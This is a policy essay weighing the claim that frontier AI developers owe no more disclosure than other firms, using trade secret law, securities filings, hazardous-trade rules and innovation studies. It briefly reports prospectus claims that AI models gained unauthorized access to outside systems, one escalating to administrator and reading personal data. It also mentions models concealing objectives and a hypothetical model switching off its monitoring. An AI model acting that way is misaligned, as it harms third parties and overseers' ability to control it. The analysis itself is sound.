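# The case that frontier AI firms owe no more disclosure than other companies

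## What the claim says, and what other companies have to disclose

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. These companies publish a good deal about the models they sell, but much less about how they train them, what their unreleased models can do, and how they use models inside the company. Using a model inside the company is called internal deployment, whether or not the company ever releases the model.

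California (SB 53 and AB 2013) and New York (the RAISE Act) have passed laws that make developers reveal some of this. Trade associations, lawyers and policy institutes have fought such bills. Much of what they write relies on the parity claim, which holds that an AI company's secrets are ordinary business secrets, so the company should have to tell the public and the state no more than any other company does.

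American companies have never all had the same disclosure duties. What a company must disclose depends on what it does, such as whether it sells shares to the public or makes products that can poison people. The parity claim can therefore mean at least three things. On the private-company reading, a frontier developer owes what a typical unlisted firm owes, which in the United States is close to nothing. On the listed-company reading, it owes the public whatever an investor would want to know. On the hazardous-trade reading, it owes what drug makers, chemical makers or banks owe, which includes continual reporting to regulators. People who argue for parity rarely say which reading they mean, though the choice settles much of the dispute even before arguments about innovation or China are considered.

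### Secret from whom

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 defines a trade secret as information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that has value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The definition is very broad about subject matter but stricter about value. Training methods fit it easily, as do model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them has the model. A record of an accident fits less well because a rival could seldom make money from it, even if it might embarrass the owner.

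Unlike a patent, a trade secret needs no registration and has no expiry date, but its protection ends once the secret is published. It does not protect against a competitor who works out the same thing independently, or who buys the product and takes it apart.

So it matters who receives the information. Public disclosure makes it available to anyone, while confidential disclosure gives it to a government body or an outside evaluator that must not publish it. A company that publishes its training method loses the secret, but it ordinarily keeps the secret if it gives the same document to a regulator under a duty of confidence. Federal employees commit a crime if they leak trade secrets they received in their work, and agencies can withhold confidential commercial information requested under the Freedom of Information Act. The 2016 Act also protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence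 to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law.

Confidential disclosure still has risks, since hackers break into agencies and an evaluator may later take a job with a rival. But these risks are smaller than those of publication, and an argument against publishing something is not automatically an argument against showing it to a regulator. Anthropic seems to accept this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, says Anthropic is willing to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

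### What private and listed companies publish

The claim requires the least disclosure if "other companies" means private ones. A private American company that raises money from investors usually files a Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, within 15 calendar days of the first sale. The form is short and lists the company's name, its executives and directors, the legal exemption it relies on, and how much it is raising. The company can answer the question about revenue with "Decline to Disclose". It publishes no accounts and no list of risks.

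A company can stay private, and avoid most public reporting, for a long time. Under the Securities Exchange Act, it must register its shares and begin reporting much as a listed company does once it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors (roughly, people who are neither wealthy nor professional investors). Employees who received their shares as pay do not count. Before the JOBS Act of 2012, the limit was 500 shareholders of any kind. In *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) partly blame that Act for letting OpenAI and Anthropic, both private at the time, raise vast sums while telling the public less about their finances and operations than listed companies of similar weight.

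This baseline is also specific to the United States. A private company in Britain has to file annual accounts that anyone can read, normally within nine months of its year-end. So even the narrowest version of parity would require different disclosures in the two countries.

A listed company has to publish much more, mostly facts that are material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider them important. It reports these facts in an annual report with audited accounts and a discussion of risks, in interim reports, and in a Form 8-K when certain events occur. For example, under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, a company that suffers a cyberattack must describe it publicly within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. The company may wait longer if the Attorney General finds that publication would endanger national security or public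 safety, and it can leave out technical details that would hamper its response.

Listed companies still keep many secrets. A soft drink company, for example, isn't expected to publish its recipe in its annual report. Companies must attach their important contracts to their filings, but they may black out terms that are immaterial and that they treat as confidential.

Materiality depends on the size of the company, so an episode that would bankrupt a startup may be too small for Alphabet, Google's owner, to have to disclose. It also depends on how much the harm matters to shareholders. The 2023 cyber rule covers incidents that compromise the company's own systems or data. If a developer's model breaks into another company's computers, the victim may have four days to disclose the incident publicly if it has listed shares. The developer has no such deadline unless the incident also compromised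 its own systems. Otherwise, it has to consider only whether investors would care.

### AI developers on the stock market

Until 2026, the listed-company reading was hypothetical for the specialist AI companies, though Google's and Meta's AI work had been part of listed companies all along. The reading has since been tested twice in practice.

SpaceX went first, filing confidentially on April 1 and publicly on May 20, as Axios reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). It listed in June, raising $75 billion. Because xAI was by then part of SpaceX, the company had to report AI as a separate segment. In SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the prospectus, the AI segment has an operating loss of $6.4 billion for 2025 and capital spending of $12.7 billion, about three fifths of the company's total. SpaceX also disclosed the power draw of its AI computing, which rose from 0.3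 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2025 to 1 gigawatt a year later. It had to list its legal troubles too, including investigations into allegations that people had used its AI products to make explicit images of others without consent. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, described the filing as one of the most significant views so far into the legal problems of running a frontier AI platform.

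Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), came out on October 26, so for nearly five months the regulator could read and question a document that the public could not see. But AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its S-1 and every earlier nonpublic draft at least 15 days before it begins its road show, the round of pitches to investors. Anthropic's shares began trading in November after a record sale of $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

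Much of the disclosed information was financial. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reported that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half of first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors. Between 5% and 7% of revenue came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's rules. Some outside experts think much of that was distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the 33 exhibits the company attached that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and that Amazon has capped its own stake at 12%.

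Private companies guard facts like these closely, and a rival could surely use some of them. Anthropic published them and still completed the largest share sale on record, which is some evidence that a frontier developer can survive losing much of its commercial secrecy. The listing rules did not require Anthropic to publish how it trains its models, so the sale is no evidence about the effects of losing technical secrecy.

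The filing contained a good deal about safety. Risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or had tried to evade oversight. Anthropic also said that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk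 factors include human extinction*). It added that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline as they get better at concealing their objectives.

These are real disclosures, and they benefit people outside the company, but a risk factor exists to tell investors how they might lose money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus presents harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and did not mention the loss of human skills. Chakravorti wants the company to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for people who bear the harms but don't own shares. Anthropic's legal form gives this request some support. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' interests against those of the people its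 conduct materially affects, and must report periodically on how it has served them. Chakravorti finds that its reports so far describe effort more than results.

These disclosures are also vague. "A large and growing share" doesn't tell readers the research speedup, which is how many times faster a developer's research goes because AI does part of it. SpaceX introduced its own risk factors with a disclaimer that its references to past events are only examples and don't indicate which of the listed risks have already occurred. It named model weights among the assets that an intruder might compromise, which tells an investor that weights are worth stealing but not whether anyone has stolen any.

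The investors also can't do much with what they learn except sell, because both listings produced what Nasdaq calls a controlled company. Elon Musk holds a majority of the votes at SpaceX. At Anthropic, a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board.

OpenAI has also been moving toward a public listing, but more slowly. In August 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would be a public company in 2027 if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). Press reports collected in FOX Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* said it was working with banks on a draft prospectus. While it stays private, it has no duty to publish the kind of figures that Anthropic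 and SpaceX published. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products with similar dangers, but for now the law treats them very differently because Anthropic has sold shares on Nasdaq. That difference makes sense if disclosure is meant to protect investors, but it is close to arbitrary if disclosure is meant to protect everyone else.

### What hazardous trades report

Banks and makers of dangerous products must follow another set of rules. The table gives one duty for each of five industries. The drug rule comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations on investigational drugs. The pesticide rule comes from the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulations under it. The chemical rule comes from the Toxic Substances Control Act, and the product rule comes from the Consumer Product Safety Act and its regulations. The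 federal banking agencies adopted the bank rule in 2021.

| Trade | What the company must report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in human trials | An unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the company suspects the drug caused | 7 calendar days after first receiving the information (15 for other serious risks, once the company finds that they qualify) | Not the report. The FDA will not confirm that the trial application exists unless someone has already made it public |
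| Pesticides | New facts about unreasonable adverse effects of a registered product | 30 calendar days after the company first has them | Safety test results, but not manufacturing processes |
| New chemicals | What the substance is, how much the company plans to make and for what use, and the health and environmental data it has | At least 90 days before manufacture begins | A notice, often with a generic name in place of the chemical's identity |
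| Consumer products | Information which reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard | 24 hours after obtaining it | Usually nothing until the company agrees to a remedy or the regulator takes action |
| Banks | A computer incident that seriously disrupts the bank's operations, or probably will | 36 hours after the bank determines that it has happened | Not the notice |

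Most of these duties begin when a company learns something, and nobody has to prove harm first. The drug and chemical rules apply even before the company has sold anything. A drug company running a trial has one week to report an unexpected death that the drug may have caused, even though it doesn't yet have permission to market the drug. For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalent would be a duty to report on internal deployment.

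A company in these industries cannot refuse to report information because it is a trade secret, but trade secrecy does limit how far the regulator may share it. Congress denied health and safety studies of chemicals the protection it gave other confidential business information, while keeping details of manufacturing processes secret. For pesticides, it also barred the EPA from knowingly giving one company's data to foreign or multinational competitors without consent. Congress has therefore addressed the concern about foreign rivals before, by restricting who may read the reports while still requiring companies to submit them.

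If "other companies" means companies in hazardous trades, parity already requires extensive reporting, most of it confidential and due on short deadlines. Someone could believe everything the industry says about the value of its trade secrets and still accept these requirements.

There is some evidence that frontier AI is dangerous enough to be treated like drugs and other products with their own disclosure rules. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from lawsuits and have every reason to include the worst case. The four models that got into other people's systems are better evidence, because those incidents happened.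 A defender of parity can reasonably answer that Congress wrote the drug and product rules for trades with long records of injury and death, and that frontier models have no comparable record yet. But the disagreement is then about how dangerous the product is, and the principle of "no more than other companies" doesn't help settle it. The argument is also circular in a way that favors the developers, because the case for more disclosure depends on evidence of danger, and they hold much of that evidence.

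### Who makes the claim

Hardly anyone makes the full claim that frontier AI firms owe no more disclosure than other companies. Parts of it appear mostly in letters to legislators about particular bills, and those letters differ more than their shared tone of alarm suggests.

The nearest thing to the full claim is a joint letter of May 2025 against New York's RAISE Act, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Eight organizations signed it: the Chamber of Progress, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Business Software Alliance, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, Engine, NetChoice, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, signed as an individual. Their complaints are mainly about review before release, yearly independent audits, and liability for what third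 parties do with a model. They say almost nothing about secrecy. But they want legislators to go after specific misuse and enforce existing law "rather than broad, pre-emptive regulation of foundational models", and anyone who holds to that consistently has to reject special duties for developers as such, disclosure included. The signatories also reject the premise of the hazardous-trade reading. They call the bill's benefits speculative, and they point out that it exempted a state-backed university project, EmpireAI, which makes little sense if models are inherently dangerous. (They wrote more than a year before Anthropic told investors about the break-ins.)

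The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, signed that letter but took a milder position in California three months later. In *Senate Bill 53* (2025), BSA endorsed the bill's intent but opposed the bill as it then stood, and asked for a single national law. So BSA objects to particular duties and does not rule out others. It argued that published safety protocols could guide bad actors, that outside audits would expose trade secrets, and that 15 days (24 hours where death or serious injury was imminent) was an unreasonably short time to report a safety incident.

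That last complaint looks weak beside the deadlines in the hazardous trades, where a bank has 36 hours to report and a toy maker has 24. BSA's better point was that the rule didn't make clear whether the deadline would run from when a company suspected an incident, reasonably believed one had occurred or confirmed it. BSA added that a clerical error that briefly gave an employee access to model weights might have counted as reportable. Regulators elsewhere have dealt with this problem. The bank's 36 hours start when the bank itself determines that an incident has occurred, and the product rules generally give a company up to ten working days to investigate before the 24 hours begin. The objection is a good reason to draft the duty carefully, but it does little to show that no such duty should exist.

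*AI Model Facts*, which Matt Perault wrote for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, proposes one special duty, a compulsory fact sheet for anyone who releases a base model. The sheet might give the model's release date, training data cutoff, supported languages and scores on standard benchmarks, along with the location of the company's headquarters. All other disclosure would be voluntary. This is more than parity, since a typical private company has to publish nothing of the sort, but it leaves out nearly everything that worries the people who want disclosure. Perault's main reason for limiting the duty is the burden on startups, which have few lawyers, and that reason has little force for a company that has just raised $81 billion. The other reason is constitutional, and it goes further than anything in the two letters. Perault reads a federal appeals court ruling, *NetChoice v.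 Bonta*, to mean that the First Amendment limits compulsory reports even when only the government will see them. On Perault's own account, though, the government has the most room to compel facts and the least to compel opinions. A law that demands forecasts of the harm a model might one day do is therefore more open to a First Amendment challenge than one that demands reports of models entering strangers' computers, because a forecast is closer to an opinion.

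Parity can also mean more disclosure. Strauss and O'Reilly hold that AI is a normal commercial technology whose risks come from competition for markets, a premise that most of the industry's defenders would readily accept. They conclude that securities rules should cover AI developers, and that Congress and the SEC should close the gaps that let large companies stay private and add AI incidents to the events that trigger a Form 8-K. They take parity to mean parity with listed companies, and think it would expose a good deal that is now hidden.

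Defenders of the parity claim rely on four arguments, whichever comparison they choose. First, secrecy encourages innovation, because a company has less reason to fund research if it cannot keep the results to itself. Second, secrecy keeps methods away from foreign rivals, who can read anything an American company publishes. Third, a company needs only to obey the law to be legitimate, so a developer that has made every legally required disclosure owes no more. Fourth, no company could secretly build a decisive lead, meaning an advantage so large that rivals and governments could no longer check the company, so the public has little to fear from what companies keep secret.

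## The argument that secrecy pays for innovation

Research is expensive and often fails. When it succeeds, a competitor who can read the result can usually reproduce it for much less than the original work cost. The competitor can then charge less because it spent less on research, and the company that did the original work may never get its money back. Companies that expect this will fund less research. So a law that makes AI developers publish their methods might lead them to develop fewer new ones.

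Monte Mann, a trade secrets litigator, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Industry Needs Transparency and Trade Secrets in Order to Thrive* (2025) that companies that must reveal what gives them an edge have "little financial incentive to invest in R&D and innovation". Mann thinks disclosure laws could hurt AI, among other industries. Villasenor (2025) makes the case more carefully in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, testimony to a House subcommittee, and calls trade secrets "a vital pillar of U.S. AI pre-eminence".

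The argument holds only if copying is much cheaper than discovery, the law requires the company to disclose the information that makes copying possible, and the company has no other good way to protect its work. The extra research must also be worth having. People rarely argue for that last premise because in most industries nobody disputes it. In AI some people do, because they want frontier research to go more slowly and wouldn't see lost research as a harm. But most legislators want the research, so critics of the argument need a reply that doesn't rely on wanting less of it.

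### Arrow's paradox

Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) is the classic statement of the problem. Information costs very little to pass on, so once somebody has made a discovery, society does best if everyone can use it for free, but then nobody has a commercial reason to make the discovery. Private companies get around this by restricting who may use what they find, and to the extent that they succeed, society makes too little use of it. Arrow still expected companies to do too little research, because using a discovery tends to reveal it and employees take what they know to other firms.

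A company that tries to sell its discovery instead of hiding it faces what economists call Arrow's paradox. A buyer can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Suppose a developer finds a way to train models with half the computing power. A rival would pay a lot for the method only if it believed the method would work on its own models, but a description detailed enough to convince the rival's engineers might also let them copy it.

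A patent mostly solves this problem, because the buyer can read the invention without gaining the right to use it. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that companies struck biomedical licensing deals about 10 months sooner after the United States began publishing patent applications earlier. Publication helped inventors sell their ideas because they could expect a patent. But a developer that publishes an unpatented training method can no longer sell it, because anyone can use it.

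### Kronman and the tobacco merchant

Arrow explains why a company would want to keep information secret. Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, uses the Supreme Court case *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817) to argue that the law should often allow this.

On February 19, 1815, a New Orleans merchant named Hector Organ learned that Britain and the United States had signed a treaty ending the War of 1812. Before the news became public, he bought 111 hogsheads of tobacco from Peter Laidlaw & Co. The seller's agent asked whether there was any news that might raise the price, and Organ apparently gave no answer. Peace ended the British blockade, and the price of tobacco rose by 30 to 50 percent. Laidlaw took the tobacco back, and Organ sued. Chief Justice Marshall wrote that Organ did not have to share the news, but that neither side could mislead the other. The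 Court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had misled the seller.

Kronman's defense of the rule rests on how people come to know things. Some knowledge takes deliberate and costly effort, and people will stop making the effort if they must give the results away before they can profit from them. Other knowledge comes by chance, or as a by-product of something the person was doing anyway, and a duty to share it discourages nobody. Courts can't cheaply find out how each litigant learned each fact, so Kronman would apply the distinction to kinds of information instead of to individual cases. (This helps with Organ, who seems to have got the news from the brother of a man who had carried it from the British fleet.)

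The standard objection is that private gain from information has no direct link to public benefit, and Whitney raises it about this case in *Economics 357*, a set of course notes. Organ's purchase may have moved the price of tobacco toward its proper level a few hours early, which was worth something to other traders, but most of his profit came at Laidlaw's expense. If silence pays that well, people will spend too much on getting information slightly before each other. The same is true of AI developers when several of them would have made a discovery within months of one another. Much of what the first firm earns is then business taken from the others, so the profit it would lose by publishing is greater than what the public would lose.

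### Why developers rely on secrecy more than patents or copyright

Secrecy matters to most industries. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018) note in *Trade secrets and innovation* that industrial managers surveyed about how they profit from inventions usually rank secrecy and lead time well above patents.

AI developers have several reasons to prefer secrecy to patents or copyright. To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months. Rivals could then use the method inside their own data centers, where the patent owner would struggle to detect it. Courts have also struck down many software patents for claiming abstract ideas since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014). Copyright protects code but not the method behind it, so a rival can read about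 a technique and write its own code without infringing. Whether copyright covers model weights is unsettled, because an automated process produces them.

Trade secret law has fewer gaps. According to Villasenor, it can cover an AI system's algorithm, its source code, how the company selects and uses training data, and what the company has learned from testing about improving performance. Villasenor also argues that a company can own a secret algorithm that none of its employees understand, which helps companies whose products are neural networks. Developers that release their weights for anyone to download also depend on secrecy, since they usually withhold the data, the code or the training method.

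Ganglmair and Reimers (2024), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, found a similar preference in other industries. When American states strengthened trade secret protection, patenting fell disproportionately for processes. A company can hide a process, such as a training method, more easily than a product on sale.

The argument is stronger for AI developers than for drug makers, because a developer that publishes its training method usually has no other legal protection for it, whereas a drug maker still has a patent on the molecule after publishing its trial results.

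### An example with numbers

A hypothetical developer is deciding whether to spend $300 million on a new training method. If the method works, the developer earns an extra $40 million a month until rivals match it and competition eliminates the extra profit.

Suppose an AI developer spends $300 million on a new method and earns $40 million for each month before rivals copy it. With an 18-month lead, the developer earns $720 million, for a profit of $420 million. If the law makes it publish the method and rivals can then copy it in three months, it earns $120 million and loses $180 million. The developer breaks even at seven and a half months, so it should not fund the project if it expects a shorter lead.

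The lead matters more if the research might fail. The break-even lead is the cost divided by the monthly profit times the chance of success:

$$\text{break-even lead} = \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{chance of success} \times \text{monthly profit}}$$

If the project has only an even chance of working, the break-even lead doubles to 15 months, and an 18-month lead brings an expected profit of $60 million. A rule that shortened the lead by four months would change that to an expected loss of $20 million, while the safe version would still make a profit of $260 million. The argument is therefore strongest for risky research, which is often the research people most want companies to do.

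These figures are invented, and they leave out some things that favor publication. A developer would probably keep some customers after rivals caught up. If every developer had to publish, each could also read the others' methods, which would make its own research cheaper. The saving would have to be large, though, because with a three-month lead even the safe project is worth funding only if its cost falls from $300 million to below $120 million.

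The example also implies a limit on how long the secrecy should last. The safe project needs a lead of seven and a half months and gets 18, so the developer would have done the research with a shorter lead. For the remaining ten and a half months, the public bears the underuse that Arrow described and gets no extra research in return. Once rivals have caught up, the developer loses nothing on this project by publishing the method, although an old method may still contain hints about newer ones.

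### What the studies found

Economists have studied how secrecy affects innovation by looking at changes in the law that made secrecy easier or harder in other industries. Nobody has run the most informative experiment, which would be to make some AI developers publish their training methods and see whether they do less research than the others.

The best support for the argument comes from Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*. American states adopted a model law on trade secrets, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, at different times, and Png used a new index of legal protection to study how research spending changed between 1979 and 1998. For the average company, the Act was associated with 3.2% more research and development in pharmaceuticals and 3.1% more in computers and office equipment. Png found no significant change in soaps and cleaners or in industrial machinery. The increase appeared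 in high-tech industries and among larger companies, as one would expect if secrecy encourages research. The effect is small, but the Act only improved protection that companies already had under older law, so losing secrecy altogether would presumably matter more.

A newer study, Cunningham and Kapacinskaite's *Keeping Invention Confidential* (2026), examined hydraulic fracturing, in which companies inject chemical mixtures into wells to release oil and gas. It covered 2014 to 2018 in states where companies must tell regulators what is in the fluid, except for ingredients they can show to be trade secrets. After Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act in 2016, companies used more secret ingredients, and more novel ones. Wells with secret ingredients were also more productive on average, but the study found that the Act added little to that advantage. These findings support the claim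 in INSEAD Knowledge's article about the study, *Want More Innovation?*, that "Stronger Trade Secret Laws Help", but more for novelty than for output. The additional secrets also meant that companies could withhold more ingredients from regulators.

Contigiani and colleagues found the opposite effect for a different kind of secrecy law. Under the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, a court can stop an employee from joining a competitor if the employee couldn't do the new job without drawing on the old employer's secrets. In the leading case, PepsiCo kept a sports drink manager from starting work at Quaker for about five months, though he had never signed a noncompete agreement. The study followed 353,889 inventors from 1976 to 2003 and compared states whose courts adopted the doctrine with states whose courts didn't. Inventors' output, measured by patents weighted by how often later patents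 cited them, fell by 4 to 6 percent where courts adopted it.

Patents are an awkward measure of innovation here, because a company that can keep secrets more easily has less need to patent. *Secrecy and Patents* (Png, 2017) associates the Uniform Trade Secrets Act with 38.6% fewer patents, even though Png's other study found that research spending rose under the same Act. Contigiani and colleagues therefore looked separately at inventions that companies were unlikely to switch from patenting to keeping secret. Output still fell, so switching can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that inventors who can't easily change jobs have less reason to prove themselves.

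This evidence counts against the idea that more legal protection for secrets always means more research. It doesn't show that forced publication would increase innovation, since the doctrine restricts workers and has little to do with what companies publish. California, where most of the big American AI labs are based, has rejected the doctrine. Even Villasenor, who wants strong protection for trade secrets, says American AI is healthy partly because people leave large companies to found their own.

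*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) is the study closest to the case of forced publication. Before late 2000, an American patent application stayed secret until the office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. A 1999 law changed this by requiring publication after 18 months. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the change, warning that it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

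Hegde and colleagues compared 316,563 American patent applications with European applications for the same inventions, which the European office had always published at 18 months. After the change, later patents cited the American patents 14.7% more, and sooner. Very similar patents became less alike and inventors abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that inventors were wasting less effort repeating others' work. Companies that the law affected more (by one standard deviation, or about 16 months of earlier publication) raised their research spending by 4%.

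The laureates seem to have been wrong, but AI developers can fairly object that the law took away only some of the inventors' secrecy and left them the patent right to exclude competitors. Inventors could also claim royalties from anyone who used the invention between publication and grant, and those who didn't seek foreign patents could opt out of early publication. A developer who had to disclose an unpatented method would lose both the secrecy and the ability to exclude competitors.

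*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines the reverse policy. During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret, on subjects such as radar and synthetic materials. Companies that received many of these orders moved their patenting out of the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms suffered most. The office lifted nearly all the orders at the end of 1945, so an application filed in 1940 could stay secret for years, but one filed in 1945 for only months. Gross compared secret patents from those two years among companies without government war research contracts, adjusting for the difference between the same years among comparable patents that were never secret. The 1945 patents were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation.

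These orders took away patent rights and sometimes kept products off the market, so secrecy alone may not explain why companies changed direction. The fall in citations is better evidence of secrecy's effect, because other inventors couldn't build on inventions hidden from them. Gross found that several years of follow-on work was lost.

Png measured how a company responds when it can better protect its secrets, while Hegde and colleagues and Gross mostly measured what others gain from reading about an invention. Both effects can be real, so the studies conflict less than they appear to. A duty to publish training methods immediately would probably reduce private research by a developer without patent protection, though nobody knows by how much. What rivals learned from one another would make up for some of the loss, and conceivably all of it.

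### Whether the argument covers test results

In the example above, publication cuts the lead from 18 months to three because rivals get the recipe. Most of the disclosures people want from AI developers would not give rivals the recipe. Suppose a developer has to report how well its model can break into computer systems, or that the model tried to switch off its monitoring in 2% of trials. A rival can't build the model from either fact. The developer might lose some customers by publishing them, but profit that depends on customers not knowing about a defect isn't a reward for research.

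Safety tests also cost money, and in some industries a competitor can save that money by using published results. A pesticide maker may rely on another company's safety studies to get its own product registered, though American law can make it pay that company for them. AI test results are harder to reuse because they describe one model, so a rival can't use them to show that its own model is safe.

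Some knowledge from testing deserves protection. Villasenor includes what a company learns from tests about how to improve performance, which is knowledge of a method. A finding that a model deceives its users is a result, while the training change that stopped the deception is a method. One report can contain both, so a disclosure law has to let companies remove the methods before publication. Villasenor objects most strongly to compulsory disclosure of "detailed information about the inner workings" of a system before anyone has reason to think it flawed. A duty to report what a model did in a test doesn't require such disclosure.

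Kronman's theory also gives little support to secrecy about defects. In *Obde v. Schlemeyer* (1960), the sellers of an apartment house knew it had termites and said nothing, and the Supreme Court of Washington held that they should have told the buyers. Kronman saw no conflict between this decision and the rule that protected Organ. An owner has good reasons to look for termites whether or not he could profit by hiding them, so a duty to disclose them won't do much to discourage looking. Developers likewise test their models because they want products that work and want to avoid lawsuits.

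The comparison isn't perfect, because some tests look for dangers to strangers, and a developer may prefer not to know about those. If it must publish whatever it finds, it can protect itself by not looking very hard. This is a better incentive argument than the one about copying, and it should worry people who draft disclosure laws. But it supports requiring the tests, as drug law does, rather than letting developers hide the results.

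Defenders of secrecy also reply that rivals can learn where to invest from facts that don't explain how anything works. In an example from Arrow's essay, somebody discovers that a certain metal resists heat, and another inventor uses the discovery without copying it, by trying chemically related metals. In AI, news that a model can do something hard shows rivals that the goal is reachable. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, but hid the model's raw reasoning and described its training only in general terms. Google and DeepSeek both released reasoning models within about four months. It's hard to know how much the announcement helped them, since they may have been working on the idea already. In any case, OpenAI announced the model voluntarily because it had a product to sell.

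The second inventor in Arrow's example also knows which metal to start from. A developer that publishes only a capability score gives other firms a much weaker hint, because they learn that the result is possible but not where to start.

The best evidence for the reply comes from company accounts. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, used differences in the size limits below which European countries exempt private companies from full financial reporting. Their data cover up to 26 countries from 2000 to 2018. Requiring another 10% of an industry's firms to report was associated with a 5% fall in the share of firms that innovate. The average firm spent less on innovation, but the industry's total spending didn't fall, because larger firms spent more. When Germany began to enforce its reporting rules in 2007, total innovation spending did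 fall in some local markets, mainly small niches with only one or two firms. Bigger competitors could apparently learn from the accounts which niches were profitable, even though the accounts didn't explain how products were made.

So the defenders are right that disclosing ordinary business facts can reduce a company's return on innovation. But the firms that suffered were mostly small ones in markets their larger rivals had overlooked, unlike the market for frontier AI models. The study doesn't show how a new duty to disclose would affect a very large company, because the largest firms in it had to report all along. It also concerns financial accounts, which Anthropic and SpaceX already had to publish when they listed their shares in 2026. For AI, it most clearly supports lighter disclosure requirements for small developers.

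The reply is strongest for models that a developer has not yet released. After release, customers and rivals can measure what a model can do, so a published score reveals little. Before release, a published score might prompt rivals to start work sooner. If that cut the developer's lead by four months, the riskier project in the example would no longer be worth funding. A law could avoid this by delaying publication until release, or by having the developer report to a regulator in confidence. Villasenor accepts confidential reports to the federal government where compliance requires them, if the government expressly promises confidentiality and keeps such demands strictly limited, because hackers may break into its databases.

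Delaying disclosure would not be enough on its own, however. If the rule tied disclosure to release, a developer that kept its best model for internal use might never have to publish anything about it. The law would have to set a separate deadline for such models or require confidential reports while they are in use.

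## What AI disclosure laws require, and the trade secret challenge to them

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires confidential reports about models that a developer uses only internally. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, along with AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data publicly. New York has passed a law much like SB 53, and the European Union has its own rules. Frontier developers therefore already owe more disclosure than most companies do, so anyone who claims they should owe no more has to argue that these laws are either unwise or invalid. xAI has sued California, arguing that AB 2013 is invalid.

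### What the laws require

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it can miss capable models trained with less. It places the heaviest duties on developers whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a weapons attack or a model escaping its developer's control. The framework must cover how the developer secures its model weights and handles the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their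 results.

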